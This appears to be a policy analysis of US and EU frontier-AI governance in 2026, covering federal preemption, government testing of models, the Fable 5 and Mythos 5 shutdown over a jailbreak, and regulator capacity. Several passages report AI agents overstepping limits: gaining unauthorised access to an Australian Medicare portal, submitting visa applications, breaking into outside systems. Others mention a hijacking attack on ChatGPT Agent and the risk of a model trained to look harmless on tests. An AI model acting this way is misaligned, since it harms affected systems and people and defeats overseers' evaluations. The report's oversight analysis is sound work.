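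The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how companies manage that risk, and incident reporting. The bill does not define "new", but the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of laws the bill targets. States could still protect children, regulate businesses and people who use AI, apply general laws such as those on fraud, and set rules for their own agencies.

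The introduced bill's preemption of state law is much narrower than the June draft's. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026), the draft would also have displaced a California law on publishing summaries of training data and part of SB 942, the state's law on marking AI-generated content. Neither law deals mainly with catastrophic risk, so the introduced bill would probably leave both in force.

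Technology companies want one set of rules for the whole country. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimated that federal preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions. The estimate is also of little use for judging the FRONTIER Act, which would affect only state laws on the catastrophic risks of AI models.

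The same is true of an example that Matt Schruers, the group's president, gave on 1 December. He complained that some state laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data needed to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The conflict may be real, but the FRONTIER Act would not resolve it, because the act leaves states free to protect minors. The case for a single rule is stronger for incident reports, where a company might otherwise have to send the same facts to several governments in different forms and by different deadlines.

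Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group ARI, raises the main practical objection, which is that the bill would displace state laws immediately, while the market in verifiers would take years to develop. The bill's deadlines support him. The under secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules and must then license a verifier, and the largest developers have up to a year after that to hire one. If licensing took six months, they could go without a verifier until two years after the bill became law. California already requires safety frameworks and incident reports, but under the bill the frameworks would not be due for a year, and officials would have 180 days to set up a system for receiving the reports.

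Carson also objected that the preemption would be permanent. The June draft had a three-year limit, but the FRONTIER Act as introduced has no expiry date. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, still cited the old limit on 1 December, when he criticised the bill for stopping states from acting for three years, which he said "is a lifetime in AI".

Permanent preemption would be worse for safety if a court struck down the federal duties. Companies might argue that forcing them to publish risk reports violates their freedom of speech. The online commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* observes that if they won, nothing in the bill would cancel the preemption along with the duties. Neither the states nor the federal government could then require the reports. Congress could prevent this by adding one sentence that keeps the preemption in force only as long as the federal duties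 are.

The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws without an act of Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. That December the president signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband funding from states with "onerous" AI laws. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's frontier safety bill, which then died in that chamber. That July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules could override state laws such as Colorado's AI Act where the two conflicted.

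The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to erase state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). No court ruled on this in the case of Colorado, which replaced its law with a weaker one in May while the Justice Department and Musk's company xAI were suing over it. Political and legal pressure can therefore weaken state laws even if preemption by executive order would fail in court.

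The November elections changed what Congress is likely to pass. On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a new FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", which would let stronger state laws stand. As of 29 November she had not published the full text. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, and Politico reported that Trahan might go ahead without him, according to Lau and colleagues. He had hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December. If Congress does not pass the current bill before its term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

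Democrats will then hold at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. They could pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require in the Senate. President Trump could veto the bill, and Democrats would be 31 votes short of overriding him in the House and 11 short in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for safety rules on frontier models, but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

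A federal floor could also be hard to apply. Fiefia plans to reintroduce his Utah bill in 2027. The version that failed gave companies 15 days to report an incident, as SB 53 does, while the FRONTIER Act gives them 72 hours. It also let whistleblowers sue and required large developers to publish safety plans. If courts compared state and federal law one provision at a time, the 72-hour deadline would override the 15-day one, but a stricter rule in the same state law would stand. If they compared whole laws, a judge would have to decide whether slower incident reports outweighed stronger duties elsewhere. Trahan could avoid much of this litigation by specifying the method of comparison in the federal bill.

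## What has happened when developers and governments have worked together?

Congress has not yet created a federal regulator for frontier AI, so cooperation in the United States has depended on voluntary agreements and on legal powers Congress granted for other purposes. The European Union has combined a voluntary code with a binding law. The results have ranged from quick repairs of serious security flaws to the sudden shutdown of two models on disputed evidence.

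### The US testing agreements

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, a small testing centre in the Commerce Department, examine their models before and after release. According to an article reposted on longform.social, the institute planned to give both companies feedback on "potential safety improvements to their models". The department renamed the institute CAISI in 2025 and CAISSI in autumn 2026.

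These agreements survived a change of government. On its first day, the Trump administration rescinded a Biden-era requirement for companies to submit safety tests (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). But it kept the testing agreements and renegotiated them to reflect its own priorities, MeriTalk reports. The voluntary agreements outlasted the requirement because the requirement came from an executive order, which a new president can cancel on his own.

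Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements on 5 May 2026. According to The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, they signed under pressure because Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials with its ability to find and exploit software flaws.

The May agreements allow testing before and after release. Developers may also give the government versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Testers need the finished product to learn whether its safeguards hold under attack, and they need the other versions to learn how much an attacker would gain if those safeguards failed.

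By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 pre-release evaluations, including some of models the public still had not seen, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. Companies clearly gave the government access, but the count does not measure how thorough the tests were or how often a company changed a model because of them.

The clearest public example of a useful result involves ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a web browser and other software for its user. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in it. An attacker who combined them with a method of hijacking the agent could have taken over the computer session it was using and impersonated the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI's researchers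 had used early access to learn how the system worked, but they found the flaws after its release, when customers were already exposed.

In the same month, Anthropic reported that American and British government testers had found ways around the filters on its models. Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards in response to one of those discoveries.

Both companies were describing faults they had already dealt with. A company has less reason to publicise a warning it ignored. In June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, so the public lost one way of hearing about such warnings. A month earlier the Commerce Department had removed details of the three new agreements from its website without explanation. Transformer also points out that the safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's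 Fable and Mythos list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, but none from CAISI. CAISI may have found nothing new, or the companies may have left its findings out.

According to CAISI's recruitment page, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, companies take part voluntarily, so a developer could release a model even if it did badly in testing.

### How the government shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5

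The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June, directed agencies to set up a system in which developers could choose to give the government access to powerful new models for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly did not authorize any licensing or preclearance requirement, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force two models off the market.

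Anthropic had released the models on 9 June. They were the same system with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong filters and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was only for a small group of trusted cybersecurity partners. Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and officials had not objected, a source close to the company told the reporters of Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Events then moved quickly:

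- **Thursday 11 June, evening.** Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way around the safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.
- **Friday 12 June, early.** Officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the latest model, according to one of them. Anthropic did not agree.
- **1 p.m.** The government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat". An Anthropic source said that it gave no further details.
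- **5:21 p.m.** Anthropic received an order to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.
- **About 10 p.m.** Users lost access to Fable. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

A US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle for influence among several people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown, and its director reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities, but the tests apparently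 had little effect on the decision.

### The evidence for the shutdown

The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a "jailbreak", a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

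Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration of how to exploit the flaw. If so, attackers could still do everything described in Amazon's report after Fable was withdrawn.

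Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. It got support from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kinds of questions that people defending a computer system would normally ask, and that the government's response was out of proportion. But Anthropic had chosen to show her the report, so her review was not fully independent.

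Officials also made an argument that did not depend on how serious this jailbreak was. One told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration, so that the government could first make sure its national security systems were adequately protected. A source familiar with the government's thinking said that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. It could be sensible to hold back a powerful hacking tool temporarily while defenders repair their systems, but the administration knew the release date in advance and intervened only after the model had been public for three days.

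Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models under a law with a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. But it complained that narrow jailbreaks affect every developer's safeguards, so if the government consistently recalled models over them, it would stop nearly all new releases.

### What Anthropic gave to get the models back

The government relaxed the order in two stages. On 26 June it let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again, although Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy officials. Four days later the government lifted the controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote publicly that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026), but his statement gave outsiders little idea of what had changed.

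*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter to Anthropic that Reuters saw. According to the letter, the company had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on procedures for current and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could restore the restrictions if Anthropic broke these promises or if circumstances changed.

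Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic says it stops Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming, which is a real drawback for customers. The benefit is smaller if other models can do the same things as Fable, because an attacker whom Fable refuses can use one of them instead.

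According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, the government's own experts thought well of the safeguards in place when the government shut the model down. Without a published assessment from CAISI, outsiders cannot verify Anthropic's account.

Some of Anthropic's new commitments could improve oversight. It promised to give designated officials earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, notify them quickly of significant jailbreaks, and provide computing power for government research. It also promised to have its technical staff work beside government evaluators during tests. This could help the evaluators learn faster, but it also means that company employees would be present while officials judged the company's product.

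The dispute also exposed the lack of an agreed way to measure how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its proposal would score each jailbreak on four things:

1. How much it adds to what an attacker could already do with other tools.
2. How many different kinds of attack it helps with.
3. How little effort it takes to turn into a real attack.
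4. How easily other people could find or obtain it.

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's discovery would score low on the first two. It might score higher on the others, because Anthropic also described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. A scale like this would help a company and a government see where they disagree. The government would still have to decide which scores justify a recall, and it shouldn't leave that to the companies whose models it might recall.

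### How OpenAI changed GPT-5.6

OpenAI went through a milder version of the same process. The White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked it to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because the model's capabilities were similar to Mythos's.

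The preview of GPT-5.6 began on 26 June with about 20 companies. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month and expected that it might have to release it in stages, but not that the government would approve each customer. OpenAI submitted names and the government responded. The Commerce Department approved a wider release after further government testing, according to Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay*, and the model became generally available on 9 July.

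OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was limiting access at the government's request but did not want this to become "the long-term default". It argued that the process kept useful tools from cyber defenders and ordinary customers. Sam Altman was more positive on the day of the wider release. He told CNBC that OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with officials, and that government testing was good if the process was understandable, fair and quick. Smillie (2026) notes in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.* that Altman did not say what the changes were. Altman also called the government's technical capabilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). The company seems to have been less happy in private. Eastland and Cook report that both OpenAI and Anthropic objected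 to the government's actions as excessive for the safety problems officials had identified.

The changes may have made GPT-5.6 safer. Nobody outside OpenAI and the government can tell, because neither has described the problems the testers found or how OpenAI fixed them.

OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, and the government gave it no formal order. But OpenAI agreed to the limits two weeks after the government forced its main rival's best models offline. A person familiar with the Anthropic case told Axios that the result was a "de-facto licensing regime", because companies would no longer want to defy the White House. Roytburg and Nolan report similar criticism from Dean Ball, the policy analyst who proposed voluntary private certification and once advised the Trump administration. He objected that the informal system had no consistent rules or firm limits on the state's power. A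 company that loses a customer or a month of sales under such a system cannot point to a published standard that it met.

The administration soon had a more regular procedure. On 4 August it discussed this voluntary review framework with a few large developers at the White House and said it did not plan to make the details public, according to Forlini (2026). The companies agreed to take part. Fortune (2026) reports that the undisclosed details include which models the framework covers and which "trusted partners" get early access. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered", and the tests behind that decision may be classified.

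The government can reasonably keep its hacking tests secret, because a developer could train a model to appear harmless on them if they were published. But that is a poor reason to hide the threshold for coverage. A small company that wasn't involved in the discussions can't plan for a review if it doesn't know whether its next model will need one.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a broader voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, and he ordered federal agencies to adopt the term. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company should monitor what its models can do and how they behave, have an internal team check that monitoring,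 hire an independent outsider to check it again, and have independent board members oversee the results.

The companies accepted deadlines for these steps at a meeting with officials on 3 December, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026).

| Layer | What the companies agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of models | Announce a process for introducing internal controls | 31 December 2026 |
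| Monitoring of models | Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Form the team | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Hire one | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | "Aim to" hold a meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The deadlines make it easier to check whether a company has an auditor on 1 January, but they help much less in judging whether the audits will be any good. The accord has no detailed technical standards for auditors to apply, according to Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord*. It also does not name the auditors, set penalties or put a federal agency in charge of compliance. Each company may hire its auditor a month before it has minimum standards to be audited against. If the company writes those standards itself, it could pass an audit by setting them low.

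Mondaq compares the accord to the internal controls and independent audits that banks and public companies already use. But financial auditors work with detailed accounting rules and can face penalties for careless work. The accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which might eventually fill part of this gap. They also acknowledged that turning the measures into law might make sense.

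In July 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration, including internal and external security testing. A year later *MIT Technology Review* found progress on testing, cybersecurity and watermarking, but thought the companies had more to do on public reports about their systems' capabilities and on ways for outsiders to report problems. It is not clear that the pledge caused the progress. Shortly before a new president took office, FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* reported that only some of the 16 signatories contacted explicitly said they would continue. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

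### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). The force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has 120 days to send the president its recommendations. Counting from the announcement, the force has until about 1 February 2027, a day after the accord's last deadlines, so it will have little time to judge whether the companies kept their promises.

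The force's report is to cover cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from excessive regulation, according to the Hindustan Times. The force will also look at risks to banks, energy, transport and the water supply. Its reported vice chairs are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and senior officials from the Defense Department and the government's personnel office. David Sacks is listed as an outside participant.

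Representative Lori Trahan, the Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, objected that the task force lacks a lasting strategy authorised by Congress. This is a serious weakness, because the task force can recommend new duties for developers but cannot create them. Its member agencies do have some powers of their own. If a company falsely claimed in public to follow the accord, for example, the FTC might be able to treat the claim as deceptive. So the task force could be more useful than its lack of formal authority suggests, but only if its members are willing to act against companies that the president has just praised for cooperating.

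### The European code of practice

The European Union took longer to reach an agreement with developers but gave it a firmer legal basis. Work on the code of practice for general-purpose AI began in September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants, including developers, academics and civil society groups. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission's AI Office led the working groups and wrote the text. One of them, Yoshua Bengio, had signed the 2023 letter. Developers could comment on drafts and attend workshops with the experts but did not control the wording. The experts published three drafts and then the final version on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late.

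The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign any of it, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act.

Meta avoids the code's specific procedures but still has to obey the Act, with less certainty about what the Commission will accept. No American agreement is backed by a similar law, so a developer that refuses CAISI's tests or leaves the White House accord has no federal duty to manage the same risks.

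The signatories' duties under the Act began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, so the first year mostly tested cooperation without penalties. The Commission said that during that year it would work with signatories that had not yet fully carried out their commitments and treat them as acting in good faith. Developers of models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

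The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The Next Web reports that the EU opened talks with the same laboratories around the time Washington settled its voluntary hacking tests. The talks followed a summer in which AI agents had broken into outside systems without being asked. They may lead to better safeguards, but they don't show how well the Commission uses its power to demand documents or restrict a model, because any government can hold talks without those powers.

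The code lets more people in government check a company than the American agreements do, because the AI Office receives the signatories' detailed risk reports. The public sees much less, because those reports are confidential and companies have to publish summaries only where necessary. An outsider can look up which companies signed, but can't tell from that how well they assess their models.

### When companies report their own incidents

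Reporting an accident takes more goodwill from a company than agreeing to an evaluation, because the company has to volunteer information that could embarrass it, often before it fully understands what happened.

OpenAI was slow to tell the Australian government that one of its AI systems had gained unauthorised access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Voluntary reporting did not fail completely, because OpenAI did eventually tell the government, but the delay made the report less useful. Until then, unless Australian officials noticed the intrusion themselves, they could not look for what the system had reached, close the gap or warn anyone affected.

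A company might have good reasons to take a few days to report a problem, since an early report may be wrong and investigators may need time to identify which system was responsible. But the company could send a short warning first and a full account later, as the European code allows for reports on new models.

The reporting laws in the United States might not have helped Australia much. Incident reports under California's SB 53 go to the state's government, and the law covers only certain kinds of serious incident, so an intrusion that injured nobody might not qualify. Laws need to require someone to tell the victim as well as the regulator, especially when the victim is abroad.

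Anthropic's agents caused a similar problem for the US government. During tests between May and August 2026, they submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website, according to a *New York Times* report cited by MeriTalk (2026). Clayton said officials had immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations fix their systems and prevent a repeat. He cited the case as a reason the Super Intelligence Force was considering mandatory incident reports, and said a company is responsible when its product hacks a website. The force's reported charter also includes the question of whether developers should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards.

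In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had reached systems outside their tests, so companies sometimes publish bad news without a legal duty to do so. But nobody can count the incidents they did not disclose. A legal duty would at least give every developer the same deadline for reporting incidents.

### Which results came from goodwill, and which from legal power?

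No law required OpenAI to let government researchers attack ChatGPT Agent or to fix the flaws they found. Cooperation was easy in this case because the flaws threatened OpenAI's own customers and took a day to repair. The 2024 testing agreements, the accord and the work on a common scale for jailbreaks were also voluntary. Of these, only the testing agreements have a record long enough to judge. They have helped to find faults, but they give officials no way to require that companies fix them.

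The government's legal power led to the shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It also led, at least in part, to Anthropic's promises to report malicious activity and work with officials on future models, because the Commerce Department made those promises a condition of lifting the controls. Anthropic had already worked with the government for nearly two years, though, and might have made some of the same promises anyway.

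Much of the other cooperation was partly voluntary and partly a response to pressure. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 after a request, but it had just seen what could happen to a company that refused such a request. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to testing while officials were alarmed about Mythos. European developers chose to sign the code, knowing that the AI Act would bind them either way. In all of these cases, companies probably cooperated more because governments could have made things difficult for them if they refused.

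Legal power did not make the government's decisions better informed. In June officials were able to stop a release within a day, but they gave the company little evidence and apparently paid little attention to their own testers. CAISI, by contrast, had technical evidence but no authority to act on it.

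## Do regulators have the technical capacity to oversee frontier AI?

A regulator whose staff can't tell a dangerous AI model from a safe one can do harm, and on one view is worse than no regulator. The staff might approve a dangerous model because the company's report looked thorough, and customers would then trust the model more than if nobody had checked it. They might block a harmless model after a vague warning, as the US government may have done in June 2026. If they asked the companies how to decide, the companies would in effect be regulating themselves with government approval.

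The objection combines five claims:

1. Governments have too few skilled people and too little money to hire more.
2. Officials cannot get access to the systems they need to examine.
3. The public bodies with expertise have no authority to act on what they find.
4. Nobody has reliable methods for measuring how dangerous a model is.
5. AI changes faster than governments can hire, test or legislate.

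Money and legislation could largely solve the first three problems. The last two would trouble even a rich and powerful regulator.

### People and money

Congress gave CAISI, the American testing centre now called CAISSI, $10 million for fiscal year 2026, as it had in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million because it also counts half of a $10 million government loan that covered only fiscal years 2025 and 2026. In November 2026, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* again gave the yearly budget as $10 million.

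The institute estimates that CAISI would need $26 million a year to test new models for the most serious risks and write basic standards. Carrying out all its tasks under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan would cost about $84 million, roughly the price of one F-35 fighter jet. The extra money would pay for broader and more frequent tests, closer work with intelligence agencies on foreign AI projects, and help with a network through which banks and utilities could warn one another of AI-enabled attacks. Both estimates are for a centre that tests and advises. A regulator would also need inspectors, investigators and more lawyers.

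The institute assumes that each technical employee costs $350,000 a year. It starts from a salary of about $195,000, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington, and multiplies by 1.8 to cover the other costs of employing someone. At that rate, the $15 million budget would pay for about 43 people and the $84 million budget for 240.

That would leave nothing for computers, so the institute adds 10% to staff costs for other overheads, then 10% of that total for outside contracts and 8% of it for computing power. Each dollar of staff costs therefore requires a budget of about $1.30 (1.10 × 1.18). The institute also expects one manager or support worker for every six to ten technical staff.

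| Yearly budget | Staff, if the whole budget went on them | Staff, after overheads, contracts and computing | Technical staff among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 29 | 22 | 19–20 |
| $15 million | 43 | 33 | 28–30 |
| $26 million | 74 | 57 | 49–52 |
| $84 million | 240 | 185 | 158–168 |

Even these figures may be too high. UK AISI had £66 million in 2025/26, according to DSIT (2025), the British government department that runs it. That is about $89 million at October 2026 exchange rates, enough for roughly 170 technical staff by the same method, but DSIT reports in its latest accounts that UK AISI has just over 100. UK AISI spends nearly $900,000 per technical employee, presumably because it pays for more computing, outside research and policy staff than the American formula includes. At that rate, $15 million would support only about 17 technical staff.

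Governments also struggle to match AI companies' salaries. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House committee in July that experts in testing models could easily earn more in the private sector, FedScoop reports. He hoped they would join the government for "tours of duty". Some very good people have gone into government, including Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. UK AISI's leaders include former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. CAISI's main problem is that it can afford so few such people.

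Congress has been slow to pay for more. A House bill to give CAISI a permanent legal basis would provide $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million. He offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre would need. Transformer's sources instead said he withdrew it because a procedural rule capped the bill at $20 million.

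### Why comparisons with Britain differ

UK AISI gets about eight times as much money as CAISI, the American centre, according to the Associated Press, and almost six times as much according to Transformer. Both can be right, because the British budget fell from £66 million in 2025/26 to a planned £60 million in 2026/27, and the American budget is larger if it includes the loan.

| UK AISI's budget | Compared with $10 million | Compared with $15 million |
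|---|---|---|
| £66 million (about $89 million) | 8.9 times | 5.9 times |
| £60 million (about $81 million) | 8.1 times | 5.4 times |

Transformer's ratio fits £66 million and $15 million, while the Associated Press's fits £60 million and $10 million.

The gap between UK AISI's budget and the American centre's will probably grow. The British government is giving UK AISI an additional £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026), or $161 million (Hürriyet Daily News, *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). The Treasury did not say how many years the money would cover. If UK AISI spent it evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, its budget would rise to £100 million a year, more than 13 times the American centre's $10 million.

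The Institute for Progress calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on CAISI if it devoted the same share of its government budget to it as Britain does to its equivalent. That figure depends heavily on what counts as the government budget. Total public spending is very roughly $7 trillion for the US federal government and $1.8 trillion for Britain, and on that basis the figure would be closer to $350 million.

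UK AISI's extra money seems to have produced more visible results. Developers' recent safety documents credit UK AISI, but not CAISI, with finding vulnerabilities, though the developers decide what the documents include. But CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, while DSIT reports that UK AISI has tested more than 30 advanced models. UK AISI may simply be able to spend longer on each one. It also has priority access to computing power worth more than £1 billion, many times CAISI's whole budget.

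The European Union's AI Office is harder to compare because it is a regulator. When the European Commission set up the office in 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff, including technology specialists, lawyers, economists and administrators. The office also has to promote AI research and help apply the rest of the AI Act, so the number of staff examining frontier models must be well below 140.

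National authorities in Europe were less prepared. By early 2025, a few months before the deadline, only three of the 27 member states had named both required authorities, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), which compares six ways of governing AI. This matters less for frontier models, which the AI Office supervises directly, than for the many other AI systems the Act covers.

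### Access to the systems

Both testing institutes have persuaded the leading developers to let them examine models, often before release, so the claim that officials cannot get access is too strong. But in the United States and Britain, companies can end this access whenever they like. Rost points out that if a company refuses to show UK AISI a model before release, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public. Outsiders therefore might not be able to tell whether UK AISI tested a model and found no problems or never saw it.

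When one agency gets access to an AI model, others do not always get it too. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helps defend America's power grids, hospitals and other essential services. According to the Institute for Progress, the agency still lacked access to Anthropic's Mythos weeks after the model's release, although defenders badly needed to know what it could do.

The European Commission now has the legal power to demand access to AI models. Other governments could pass similar laws without hiring new experts, but they would need experts to use the access well. Models that companies use only internally would remain the hardest to examine.

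### Authority and independence

Transformer observes that nobody in the federal government or at an AI company is legally required to act on CAISI's findings. UK AISI has no more formal power but has more influence. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre and advises existing regulators, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. This influence can disappear when a prime minister or adviser leaves, and companies can still ignore it.

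CAISI's leaders have not stayed long enough to build much influence. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, where he had worked. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. Arvind Raman, who runs CAISI's parent institute, took over temporarily, and the centre still had no permanent director in November.

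In June, the administration also stopped the centre from publishing test results. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House to let it publish again where possible. He argued that open results help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in the Chinese company DeepSeek's models help businesses avoid unsafe products. He also noted that the president's June order had assigned the Treasury and two security agencies to build classified tests of AI hacking. Some results would help attackers and should stay secret, but that does not justify withholding everything CAISI used to publish.

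In October, Reuters relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official cited problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. In November, the Associated Press reported that the White House had asked CAISSI officials to report to it informally, according to two anonymous former government officials.

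Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money. They have a point, since the people who decided to shut down Fable seem to have paid little attention to the centre's tests. But unless the centre publishes its findings, outsiders cannot tell whether White House officials listened to its experts or overruled them. Letting it publish a summary of each assessment, with dangerous details removed, would make the new arrangement much less worrying.

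A law could protect the centre better than a promise could. The House bill would make it harder for a president to abolish CAISSI and would commission a study of whether to move it out of its parent institute and give it more powers. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it out of the Commerce Department entirely, because the department's main purpose is to promote economic growth, which may sometimes conflict with safety.

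### Methods of measurement

Hiring more staff would not solve every problem, because some of the tests regulators need do not exist. For example, there is no standard way to test how safely AI agents act in the real world. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. Older tests check only whether the agent booked the right flight, so it could pass even if it first bought and cancelled three other tickets. To catch serious mistakes like this, testers have to examine every step.

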